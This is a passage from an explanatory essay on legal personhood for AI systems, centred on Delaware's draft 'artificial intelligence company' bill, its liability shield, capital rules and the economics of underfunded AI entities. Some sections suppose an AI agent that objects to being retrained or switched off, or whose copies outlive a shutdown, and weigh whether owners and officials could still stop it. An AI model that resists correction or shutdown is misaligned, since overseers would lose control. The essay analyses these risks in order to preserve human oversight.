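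The legal position is much more ordinary. Andon Labs employs the staff and, as Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports, signed the three-year lease. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs asked Luna to review an employee's attendance. Luna suggested a formal warning, then recommended dismissal after further guidance from the company, and human staff checked the decision before carrying it out. A post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, also mentions consulting "the Board" about problems such as broken tools. A customer injured by a falling shelf could sue Andon Labs.

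ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, claimed on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio without direct instruction, and had obtained a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). JBizNews attributes the story to ClawBank, and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* says the agent "purportedly" acted without direct human intervention. Neither account independently confirms the claim.

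Ohio's company register could show that Aineko LLC exists, but not whose idea the company was, and filing the papers does not make someone the owner. The IRS normally requires an applicant for a tax number to name a human being as the "responsible party", so Manfred's form probably has a person's name on it. Software that fills in such forms is already sold commercially. Later that month, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) advertised a service that lets a customer's AI agent set up an LLC and open its bank account in a single conversation.

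### How much control would remain?

If Bayern's technique works, nobody inside the company can close it, replace the program or correct a bad decision. But regulators can still fine the company or forbid it to trade, its creditors can seize its assets, and the state that registered it can seek to dissolve it.

As with any AI-run company, dissolution would not by itself stop the program. The company continues to exist during the winding-up, and Bayern points out that an algorithm might control that stage too. But a court can appoint a person to wind up the company instead. Mary gave up control of the program when she transferred it to the company, but because that made it company property, the appointed person would take charge of it along with the bank account. That person could then have the program switched off, provided the court could find every copy.

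Accountability would suffer more. Anyone the company injured could sue it and collect whatever it owned. If the account was empty, there would be no current owner to pursue, and veil piercing requires an owner who abused the company. Mary might still be liable for fraud, or for carelessness before she left, but LoPucki doubts that this would cover everything. If Mary told the program only to make money and it later chose to commit a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended it, and could be left with a lesser charge of recklessly launching the program.

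Courts have tested almost none of this. Bayern's 2019 defence of the technique cites no ruling that upholds or dissolves a memberless company run by software, and he expects the harder questions to stay open until real disputes arise. Neither Ooki DAO nor Andon Market is such a company, because Ooki DAO had human voters and Andon Market has a human-run company behind it. If a court in one state refused to recognise the zero-member LLC, courts in other states could still decide differently. A favourable ruling would have a wider effect, because other states normally accept the home state's law on who may run a company.

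## What would Delaware's proposed AI company change?

Bayern's method for building an ownerless company works only if the founder can leave. Delaware's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2 June 2026), would instead create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which must always have exactly one owner. An AI agent would manage the AIC, which would dissolve if its owner disappeared.

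The bill grew out of a joint resolution of July 2025. According to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), the resolution prepared for a sandbox, a supervised trial in which regulators relax some rules for the firms they admit. Government Technology reported that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, thought at the time that an AI agent probably could not form an LLC because the state's rules involve too many "human touches". By December she had formed a group to investigate how a sandbox might work, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025). In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware (2026).

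The bill is still a draft, so the clauses below may change. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature, and linked to the June text. State representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027.

### One owner, one AI manager

Suppose Mary wants an AI agent to run a parcel delivery business. Only companies and similar entities can apply to join the trial, so she first sets up Mary Holdings LLC. If officials approve the application, Mary Holdings forms the AIC and becomes its sole owner, or "member". It files a statement of the AIC's purpose and appoints the AI agent as manager. The agent then runs the business without routine human supervision and must keep a signed record of everything it does.

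The owner must put in enough money to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means it must pass five tests. The AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts on time. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to it. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as damages in a lawsuit the AIC might lose. The draft gives no figure for the minimum.

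A committee with ten voting members decides who may take part. The Secretary of State chairs it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the head of the state's AI Commission also have seats. The committee may excuse an applicant from particular state rules if the agency that enforces them agrees, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. Each test can last up to 24 months.

An AIC may do any lawful business except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but doubted that a company would do it. The committee would therefore be largely responsible for keeping AICs out of dangerous work.

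During the trial, the draft lets an AIC test its product only with other entities, a term that excludes individual people, so a shop like Andon Market, which sells to passers-by, would not qualify. Before doing business with anyone, the AIC must disclose that it is part of a temporary test, that its owner has a liability shield, and that Delaware does not endorse it. These disclosures would not reach a bystander whom the AIC injures.

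The bill might also allow an AIC that no human ultimately owns. It bars one AIC from owning another, but it lets an ordinary Delaware LLC own one without requiring that a human own or control the LLC. A founder might try to use an LLC with no members. Applicants must name an individual as their contact and disclose the legal history of their key staff, so the committee would have a good chance of noticing and could refuse the application.

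An AI agent can already make most of the decisions in an ordinary LLC, without a committee's permission or a minimum amount of capital, so it isn't obvious why Mary would form an AIC. Zeberkiewicz says the incentive is the liability shield. But an LLC's owner already has limited liability, so the AIC's appeal depends on how much more protection it offers.

### What the shield covers

As with an ordinary LLC, the owner is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the owner. But the victim of an underfunded subsidiary can sometimes argue that the owner is liable because the subsidiary was just its instrument or was acting as its agent. The draft blocks both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalised when it caused the harm.

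Even an owner who provided enough capital is liable in two situations. One is using the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law. The draft defines "willful" unusually broadly, to include a person who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The other is causing or allowing business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. An owner who never reads the agent's records therefore risks liability. This partly addresses the worry that limited liability lets owners stop watching, but it does little about an agent that is dangerous while staying within the law and its stated purpose.

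The draft also keeps the owner liable for its own conduct. If Mary Holdings gives the agent an out-of-date map and a delivery robot drives onto a footpath, the victim can sue Mary Holdings for its own carelessness. This rule could matter more than the two listed exceptions. The owner chooses the agent and may retrain it, so almost any victim could claim that the owner chose or trained it badly. If courts readily accept such claims, the shield will give owners little protection.

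Another clause makes it easier to win a case against the AIC itself. Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish when the decision-maker is software. The Delaware General Assembly draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent has stored or can work out from its abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. Suppose the agent sells a van and tells the buyer that the brakes are sound, although its files contain an inspection report showing that they are faulty. The AIC could not escape a fraud claim just by saying that no human had read the report.

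For an agent trained on much of the internet, "can work out" might cover an enormous range of facts. The word "presumed" suggests that an AIC could try to prove that its agent did not know something, but the draft doesn't say how. The presumptions apply to the agent and the AIC, not to the owner, so they would help the van's buyer win a judgment but would not give the buyer access to Mary Holdings' money.

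### An invented $4 million accident

Suppose Mary's company is called Swift Parcels AIC, and its stated purpose is to deliver parcels with wheeled robots. It has $500,000 in cash and no debts. One of its robots hits Omar, a pedestrian, and a court orders Swift Parcels to pay him $4 million. Omar collects the $500,000, which leaves $3.5 million unpaid.

Whether Omar can get the rest from Mary Holdings depends on the AIC's finances and conduct at the time of the accident. It also depends on a second duty in the draft, which requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised. The table shows the amounts Omar would receive, ignoring legal costs and assuming that Mary Holdings can pay.

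| Situation at the time of the accident | From Swift Parcels | From Mary Holdings, if the shield prevails | From Mary Holdings, if the top-up duty prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequately capitalised, with a minimum of $250,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | $3.5 million |
| Undercapitalised, with a minimum of $750,000 | $500,000 | About $250,000, or up to $3.5 million if a court treats the AIC as the owner's instrument or agent | $3.5 million |
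| Outside its purpose, and the owner knew or should have known | $500,000 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

In the first row, Swift Parcels has twice the minimum, which the table assumes is enough for its type of business. The shield protects Mary Holdings from the argument that Swift Parcels was only its instrument, so Omar gets nothing more from Mary Holdings unless he can show that it was itself careless.

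In the second row, Swift Parcels was already about $250,000 short before the robot hit anyone. Mary Holdings should have paid that sum in, and Omar can make it do so now. The remaining $3.25 million is harder to recover. The shield's exception for owners who fail to capitalise the company is narrower than Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's description suggests. It removes the owner's protection against the instrument and agent arguments, but Omar still has to win one of them. He might struggle with the agent argument, because an agent in law normally acts under someone's control, and Mary Holdings could reply that the statute put the software in charge.

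For the third row, suppose the agent had started using drones and one hit Omar. If drone flights had appeared in the agent's records for three months, Mary Holdings should have known about them and would be liable even if Swift Parcels had plenty of capital. If the first flight was that morning, Mary Holdings could probably still rely on the liability shield.

### Does the top-up duty cancel the shield?

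The accident gives Swift Parcels a $4 million liability. The company has $500,000 in assets, and its minimum capital is $250,000, so it needs more than $4.25 million in assets to be adequately capitalised again. The owner "must" make further contributions as necessary to keep the company adequately capitalised, and a creditor can enforce that duty on the company's behalf. Omar could therefore demand that Mary Holdings pay just over $3.75 million into Swift Parcels, enough for the company to pay him in full and keep its minimum capital, and limited liability would not protect Mary Holdings from that demand.

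A court could accept this. The draft counts contingent liabilities, and Omar's claim was at least a contingent liability as soon as the robot hit him. The duty to contribute has no upper limit. Creditors can enforce it, which makes most sense if the drafters expected them to do so when an AIC could not pay. The shield only stops the owner from being liable "solely" because it is the owner, while this duty has its own clause and is owed to the AIC.

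Under the other reading, the top-up duty is a rule about running the business. The owner must keep enough money in the AIC for its normal risks and replace ordinary losses, but need not fund every judgment after a disaster. The shield clause supports this reading, since it states that the owner is not liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Under another clause, once an AIC has dissolved, claimants can recover from the owner only what the AIC distributed to the owner after dissolution. One can also argue that legislators would hardly create a shield and then remove it a few pages later. Zeberkiewicz says that the point of the AIC, as with an LLC, is that owners are not automatically liable for its debts.

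The top-up reading fits the wording of the duty better, but a judge might well choose the shield reading because it fits the bill's purpose. An unlimited duty to contribute would make an AIC worse for its owner than an ordinary LLC, where creditors can normally enforce only contributions the owner has promised. The legislature could settle the question by specifying in one sentence whether liability from an accident triggers the duty.

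Jenkins (2026) reports in *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”* that the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton also questions whether the AIC would give owners the intended protection. The conflict between these clauses is a good reason for doubt, whichever reading a court eventually adopts, because investors can't rely on the protection until the court rules.

Even if Omar won, he might not collect $4 million, because Mary Holdings, not Mary, owes the top-up. Applicants must prove they have enough capital when they apply, but the draft does not clearly require them to keep a reserve for later top-ups. If Mary Holdings had $100,000 left, Omar would get only that amount from it, and Mary would keep her house unless she was personally at fault or a court pierced the LLC's veil. Compulsory insurance could help him more, but the draft only allows AICs to buy insurance, so the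 committee would have to make it a condition of entry.

### Would other states honour the shield?

Suppose the robot hit Omar in Philadelphia, and he sues in Pennsylvania. American courts follow the internal affairs doctrine, which applies the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal organisation, including what the managers owe the owners. Companies therefore don't have to follow fifty different sets of rules for choosing a board, but the doctrine is also why LoPucki worries that a company can pick its governing law by choosing where to register.

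The law of a company's home state does not normally govern how the company treats outsiders. If a Delaware company's van hits a Pennsylvanian in Pennsylvania, a court would probably apply Pennsylvania's accident law. The owner's liability concerns both the company's structure and how much an outsider can collect. Courts usually apply the home state's law to this question, and most states have statutes that require it for LLCs from other states.

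Under the draft, Delaware law governs an AIC's internal affairs and its owner's liability for its debts. In accident cases, another state's law governs the AIC's own liability if the usual rules for choosing between states' laws require it. Delaware cannot write those rules for Pennsylvania's courts. The judge in Philadelphia would probably use Pennsylvania law to decide whether Swift Parcels was careless, and Delaware law to decide whether Mary Holdings must pay Swift Parcels' debt. If Omar also claimed that Mary Holdings had trained the agent badly, Pennsylvania law would probably apply to that claim too, because it concerns the owner's own conduct.

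The judge might also refuse to apply the shield. An AIC is not an LLC, so another state's statute on out-of-state LLCs might not cover it. Courts can also decline to apply another state's law if it violates a strong public policy of their own state, and a state that has banned AI personhood might have such a policy. LLCs faced a similar problem after Wyoming passed the first modern LLC statute in 1977. For years, businesses could not be sure that other states would respect the owners' limited liability. The uncertainty faded as every state passed an LLC law.

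Courts outside Delaware would probably be more likely to honor the shield in contract cases than in accident cases. A business that signs a contract with an AIC has received notice of the shield, and by signing it agrees that Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles company disputes, will hear any case about the deal. Omar made no such agreement, so a Pennsylvania judge would have much more reason to protect him than a supplier who knowingly took the risk.

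During the trial, Delaware could reduce this uncertainty through agreements with other states, which the draft lets the committee sign so that AICs can operate there. But an agreement between regulators would not bind a court in a case like Omar's unless the other state's legislature also changed its law.

### Who could stop the AI?

Officials would have a lot of power to shut an AIC down. The Secretary of State, or someone she appoints, could immediately suspend the owner's participation and order the AIC dissolved. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that the owner had done, was doing or was about to do one of several listed things, which include breaking the law, straying from the approved plan and harming the interests of Delaware or its residents. This power goes further than the one Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe, which would let officials ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve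 an AIC.

Under the draft, the owner could appeal to the committee that the Secretary of State chairs, but the committee's decision would be final. This would make a shutdown fast and hard to obstruct, but it would also give the owner little protection against a bad decision. An outsider who thinks the committee should have shut an AIC down could not appeal either.

As an unpaid creditor, Omar can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC for cause, for example because it lacks enough capital or is acting outside its purpose. The Attorney General can make the same request.

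The Delaware General Assembly draft, unlike ordinary company law, also deals with software that might keep running after the company closes. Applicants must swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent when the trial ends, or earlier if officials suspend them. A guardian with legal authority but no access to the servers would not meet this standard. Applicants must also describe their emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity.

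The promise may still provide less control than it suggests. The draft does not require officials to test the off-switch before admitting an AIC, and it has no specific provision for copies of the agent on other computers. It also does not specify whether "terminate" means suspending the agent or deleting it. Investigators might need to examine the agent to find out why it drove a robot into Omar. The owner must keep records of the agent's inputs and outputs for at least two years after leaving the trial, but the draft does not expressly require the owner to preserve the agent itself.

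Owners may normally dissolve an AIC whenever they want. But the draft lists the rules that an AIC's operating agreement cannot change, and the right to dissolve the company is not on the list, so Mary Holdings might be able to sign an agreement that delays or removes this right. The committee could refuse such an agreement during the trial. If Delaware later made AICs permanent without a committee, it would be sensible to add the right to the list.

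### Who could correct it?

The owner may change the agent's structure, abilities and training. The operating agreement must summarise all three, but the owner has to amend the agreement only if a change would make the summary wrong. So if a robot controller brakes too late, Mary Holdings could retrain it without asking the agent or a court. However, if Mary Holdings rents the agent from a larger AI company, it may have a legal right to change the software but no practical way to do it.

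It is less clear whether the owner could overrule a single decision. Suppose the agent plans to spend $300,000 on new robots, and Mary Holdings thinks this is reckless. Under the draft, the agent runs the business, and the operating agreement cannot change this. But the agent must also follow the operating agreement, which might include a spending limit. A court could uphold a rule that purchases over $100,000 need the owner's approval, or it could decide that the rule takes away the agent's authority to run the business. In that case, Mary Holdings could replace or retrain the agent but could not directly cancel the order, even though the bill's supporters emphasise supervision.

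An agent that objected to being retrained or switched off could not use the AIC to go to court, because the draft allows only the owner to start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file lawsuits, but under the draft the owner would have to decide to sue. The operating agreement binds the agent, and only the AIC and the owner may enforce it.

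The owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but it seems unlikely that the AI could use them to stay switched on. A similar duty could lead an AI's guardian to resist a shutdown. Here, however, the owner owes the duties to the company, not the software, and controls the lawsuits that could enforce them. If the court appoints a receiver to wind up the company, the receiver might try to enforce them for the creditors' benefit.

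### How easily could Delaware take the status back?

On paper, the AIC is one of the most revocable forms of legal personhood anyone has proposed. The legislature could amend or repeal the AIC law at any time, and the change would apply to existing AICs. The sandbox would start within six months of the bill becoming law and last 30 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

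However, the timetable is flawed because legislators might have to decide on an extension before the committee publishes its final report. The committee must publish the report within six months of the end of the last trial. If that trial ran until the sandbox closed, the deadline could fall after the act had expired. The committee may publish interim reports, but does not have to.

The draft also gives each AIC "perpetual duration", subject to other limits in Delaware law. Owners would have to wind down their tests when their time in the sandbox ended, but the draft has no express rule for an AIC that still exists when the act expires. Omar might still be suing Swift Parcels then. It would be safer for the act to state that the shield, the top-up duty and his claim all survive until the case is over.

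Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to be able to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into the state's permanent law if the trial goes well. Spotlight Delaware reports that she told a June meeting that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Taxes and fees from companies already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. LoPucki warned that registration income makes states reluctant to regulate companies strictly. Patibanda-Sanchez, who hopes for that income, would also set the minimum capital and chair the committee.

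The trial would not make Delaware depend much on AICs for revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so even 20,000 of them would bring in only $20 million, or 1 percent of what Delaware already collects. If the AIC became permanent and thousands of firms built their businesses around it, it would be harder to abolish, regardless of the repeal clause.

### The argument over the bill

Patibanda-Sanchez wrote the public case for the AIC with John Nay, the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software. They argue that AI agents will trade whether or not the law provides for them, and that a ban would probably fail. In their view, if the United States doesn't offer these agents a supervised legal form, they will move offshore and use anonymous systems that courts cannot reach. They say an AIC would give victims a company to sue, with capital and records of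 what the agent did.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, said at its June meeting that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that no party is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. Morgan Stanley is a poor example, because a bank is accountable for its software's trades. No party is clearly accountable for agents with no identifiable owner, but those agents could not join the sandbox.

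The offshore argument has a similar weakness. A business that wants to avoid every court has no reason to accept a committee, a capital requirement and an off-switch. The AIC would mostly attract firms that Delaware can already reach, and some of them would otherwise have run the AI themselves and paid for all the harm it did. For those firms, the bill would strengthen shutdown and record-keeping but might weaken accountability. The best argument for the bill is that it offers an alternative to Bayern's memberless LLC, but the draft doesn't prohibit such LLCs.

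Critics have focused on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it seemed too generous and lacked a well-developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. But the draft would make Skynet's owner liable if the owner should have known that the system had exceeded its stated purpose.

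Sources also disagree about Norm Ai's role. Spotlight Delaware names Zeberkiewicz as the principal drafter, while *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, says the proposal was "drafted alongside Norm Ai". Fortune first published the article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez under a headline saying that Patibanda-Sanchez "partners with Norm Ai" to propose the AIC. The next day's version, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, left the firm out of the headline but still said that it led a partnership to develop the framework for working with industry. Norm Ai's introduction to the article calls it an announcement of the firm's partnership with the state.

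None of this shows which clauses Norm Ai wrote, if any. But The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reasonably objects that the proposal's public advocates are the official who would run the trial and the founder of a firm helping to build it. A company that sells compliance software could also profit from a law that requires AI-run businesses to keep records and satisfy regulators.

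Secrecy makes this harder to assess. Most records that firms give the committee or the Secretary of State would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, which Quinn says raises questions about transparency and accountability. Firms would have to report harmful incidents to the state, but journalists could not use that law to obtain the reports. Other government agencies could see them, and Omar could still ask a court to make Swift Parcels hand over its own records. The usual defence, that firms will not share trade secrets if competitors can read them, might justify hiding the agent's code, but it is a weak reason to hide the fact that a robot injured someone, especially in a trial that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say would happen "in daylight".

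On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer to ask for documents about the proposal. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced an investigation into its "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". According to TechSpot, Comer wants details of safety assessments and of the industry's involvement, and has warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Such a federal law could override Delaware's statute before any court had decided how the shield and the top-up duty interact.

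## If an AI can be liable, do the people behind it stop paying?

A legislature could let victims sue an AI and leave its makers and owners as liable as before. But proposals for AI liability often also protect the people behind the AI, as Delaware's draft does. If the AI's own money then runs out, its victims go unpaid, and its owner has less reason to prevent the harm.

### Why sue the AI at all?

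Supporters have in mind cases like the Law Commission's example of a cleaning robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The family may be unable to prove that any human was careless. If the robot were a legal person with its own $1 million fund, and the law made it pay for every injury it caused, the family would only need to show that it had injured the child.

*Robot Rules* (Turner, 2019) suggests that legal personality could be an "elegant solution" where responsibility for an AI is hard to assign, especially if the AI could hold assets and people could verify its identity. *AI and legal personhood* (Novelli, 2022) favors the idea because it might distribute the cost of unpredictable harm efficiently. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) argues that legislators should design a limited legal status now as a precaution, without waiting to learn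 whether AI is conscious, because existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute some AI actions to developers, operators or users, and the harm could be severe.

This argument depends mostly on the fund, and a fund can exist without making the AI a legal person. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, points out that the law can impose strict liability, or liability without proof of fault, on the humans and companies involved. But Baeyaert accepts that such rules often assume a clear chain of causes and an identifiable defendant, and an AI service may involve many firms. Making the AI a legal person would supply a defendant, though the family would still have to show that this AI caused the damage.

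*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends limited liability for the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Owners cannot perfectly monitor their AI agents, so holding them fully liable may be unfair and may not change what the agents do. Limited liability would also encourage owners to put their agents into A-corps, where the law can find them. Owners could still lose whatever they invested.

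### A defendant with nothing to lose

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the best-known case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They write that a law could make a robot's creators put money into its account, but the money could be taken out just as easily. Once the account is empty, the robot is judgment-proof. A court can still send a penniless human to prison for some wrongs, or at least extract an apology, but neither would have much effect on a robot.

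An early case that Turner discusses shows the difficulty of punishing a program. A Swiss art group gave a program called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 a week to spend on an illegal online market, where it bought ecstasy pills, among other things. The Swiss authorities seized the program and later returned it to the artists, but the seizure could not have made it any more likely to follow the law.

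A more capable agent might respond better to fines. If its developers trained it to protect its budget, it could learn to avoid whatever led to a fine. But this would depend on the training, so the law would still need to give the developers a reason to train the agent well.

Bryson and her co-authors worry most that people will use a robot's legal personhood to avoid their own liability. Chesterman calls this risk "reversing accountability". In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the decision as a direct refusal to separate an AI from the company that uses it. The airline's argument would have been much stronger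 if a statute had made chatbots legal persons.

Courts can sometimes hold the people behind a legal person liable, but they may not know how to do so with a new kind of legal person. Bryson and her co-authors give the example of the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The price of tin collapsed in 1985 and the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the creditors had dealt with the council, not its members. No precedent or general principle allowed the judges to make the states pay.

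The tin creditors were mostly banks and metal traders, who could have asked the states for guarantees before lending. A pedestrian hit by an underfunded robot would have no such chance.

Bryson and her co-authors conclude that AI systems should never become legal persons, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They accept that very careful planning might produce ways to hold robots to account, and the Tin Council case mainly shows the danger of creating a legal person without specifying who pays when it can't. A legislature could specify who pays, but the AI person might still not be worth creating.

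### How a cap on losses changes an owner's choices

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the fund matters even before anyone is hurt. Suppose a delivery robot has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of damage in a year, and a better sensor that costs $30 would cut the chance to 2%. The sensor is worth fitting because it reduces the expected damage from $100 to $20.

An owner who must pay for all the damage buys the $30 sensor because it reduces the owner's expected loss by $80. Now suppose the robot belongs to an entity with $200, and the owner can lose only that. The sensor then cuts the owner's expected loss from $20 to $4. That $16 saving is less than the sensor's price, so the owner doesn't buy it.

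The sensor pays for itself only if the owner's possible loss, multiplied by the reduction in risk, is more than the sensor costs. The break-even loss is therefore $30 divided by 0.08, or $375.

| Most the owner can lose | Owner's expected saving from the sensor | Does the owner buy it for $30? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (full liability) | $80 | Yes |
| $375 | $30 | Indifferent |
| $200 | $16 | No |
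| $100 | $8 | No |

With $200 in the entity and no sensor, victims bear an average of $80 a year in unpaid damage. Real owners also care about their reputations and about regulators, so some would buy the sensor anyway, though no longer because of the liability rule.

The cap also affects whether the owner keeps the robot on the road at all. Suppose no sensor exists, and the robot earns its owner $60 a year while causing $100 of expected damage. An owner with full liability would stop using it. An owner who can lose only $200 expects to pay $20 a year, so they would keep using it for an expected profit of $40. Liability can therefore matter even when owners can't control what an AI does, because they can still decide not to run it. This weakens the argument in *How to Count AIs* that liability achieves little in such cases.

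### Many entities, one model

In a 2026 economic model, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank applies this kind of reasoning to AI (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and "asset partitioning", which keeps an entity's assets and debts separate from its owner's. He asks when such personhood is compatible with efficient care, where people take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

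An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many poorly funded ones. Owners have long done this with ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi complained that its owner had divided the fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner pay personally. Each of those companies required its own paperwork, whereas software could set up thousands of AI entities with little effort.

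Suppose the law requires $100 of capital for every delivery robot. A company with 100 robots must hold $10,000, enough to pay for ten of the accidents above. If the owner gives each robot its own entity, the total is still $10,000, but each victim can collect only $100. Zucca finds that entities with a few units each still give the owner most of this protection. With three robots per entity, a victim could collect $300, still less than the $375 needed to make the sensor worthwhile.

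Many entities may also run on the same model, so a single defect can make them all cause harm at once. Suppose 1,000 firms run one robot each, and each robot has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1,000 accident. If the accidents are unrelated, an insurer expects about ten claims a year and can cover them by charging each firm a little over $10. If they all come from one defect, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the average is the same, but the insurer will probably receive no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one year. It would owe $1 million after collecting roughly $10,000 a year.

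The firms using the model can't repair such a defect, so the developer's incentives matter most. Yet according to Zucca, the developer pays for only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause under current liability rules. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Once the lender has passed on the risk, it has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. Investors with senior claims lose money only after everyone else has, and they can at least study the loans and refuse to buy. The victims of an AI defect also lose only when the entities' money has run out, but they never chose the risk and cannot price it.

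Financial regulators require lenders to keep at least 5% of the risk in a securitisation. The same share would give a developer very little reason to prevent harm here. If each of the 1,000 firms has $200, they can pay $200,000 of the $1 million, leaving $800,000 unpaid. A developer responsible for 5% of the unpaid amount would owe $40,000. Suppose $5,000 of extra testing each year would eliminate the defect. The testing would prevent $10,000 of expected damage a year but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $400.

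Zucca calculates that efficient care would require the developer to bear nearly all of the loss that the firms using its model can't pay. Customers who could see the developer's safety testing would pay more for a safer model, to protect their own $200. If nobody could see that work, the developer couldn't charge more for it and would have to bear the full harm.

He also criticises capital rules that aim only to keep firms solvent. Under the EU's 99.5% standard, an insurer should have enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a shared defect had a 0.4% chance of appearing each year, or one in 250, a firm could meet the standard without holding any capital for it. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would save the firm almost nothing, because if the defect did appear, the firm would still go bankrupt and leave the same victims unpaid.

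Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if the law added together the liabilities of all entities under common control, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held enough capital to pay. Regulators would also have to judge capital rules by the incentives they create, not only by whether firms stay solvent.

Under these conditions, the liability shield would mostly protect firms that use an AI model, while the model's developer could lose a great deal. That seems appropriate for defects that only the developer can fix, but less so when a firm gives a sound model a reckless task. The conditions would also be hard to enforce against owners who hide their connections, or against a developer with no money who releases a model for anyone to download. How small the developer's share is today depends on the country and on what a victim can prove, so the theoretical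 model is better evidence about which rules would work than about how badly existing ones fail.

### Capital, insurance and veil piercing

A minimum-capital rule would solve the sensor problem if it required at least $375 in capital for each robot and the owner couldn't split the fleet. Delaware's draft applies its capital test to each AIC separately, so it would have the same problem with splitting if one owner could form several AICs. Capital set aside for ordinary accidents would also run out quickly if many robots had the same defect.

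Compulsory insurance could do better. An insurer covering the full $1,000 might charge $100 a year for a robot without the sensor and $20 for one with it, before adding its own costs. The owner would then save $80 by fitting the sensor, the same as under full liability. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the robot has the sensor. If it charges everyone the same, the owner saves nothing by fitting one, compared with $16 under the underfunded entity. The victim would still be paid, but the owner would have less reason to be careful.

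Shared defects are even harder to insure, because an insurer that might face 1,000 claims at once would probably limit its total payout or refuse to cover the model. The state could cover the remaining losses, but then taxpayers would bear a risk that the developer created.

If the owner in the sensor example thinks a court might pierce the veil and make it pay the remaining $800, the sensor becomes more attractive. But it would be worth buying only if the owner expected this in more than about 22% of accidents, and courts are unlikely to pierce the veil that often. Bryson and her co-authors quote two American scholars, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who compared veil piercing to lightning because it is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". An owner who provided the legal minimum and committed no fraud could reasonably expect to escape it.

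*How to Count AIs* accepts that its liability shield might turn out to be too generous. Courts could then more often pierce the veil or apply the rule that employers pay for harm their employees cause at work. As a last resort, a legislature could make the owners' liability unlimited. These options make the proposal more cautious than a permanent shield. But somebody would have to notice the problem first, and when AIs share a rare defect, the first clear sign could be a disaster that nobody can pay for.

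A legislature could grant AI systems legal personhood without shielding their creators from liability. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI called Orphan that leaves its creator, Parent, and sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc. Parent would remain liable for whatever Orphan did before the company existed. Even if the law allowed companies without any human owner or manager, it could still make Parent strictly liable for what Orphan does afterwards. Victims could then seek compensation from both Parent and the company.

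### Should a more autonomous AI get a bigger shield?

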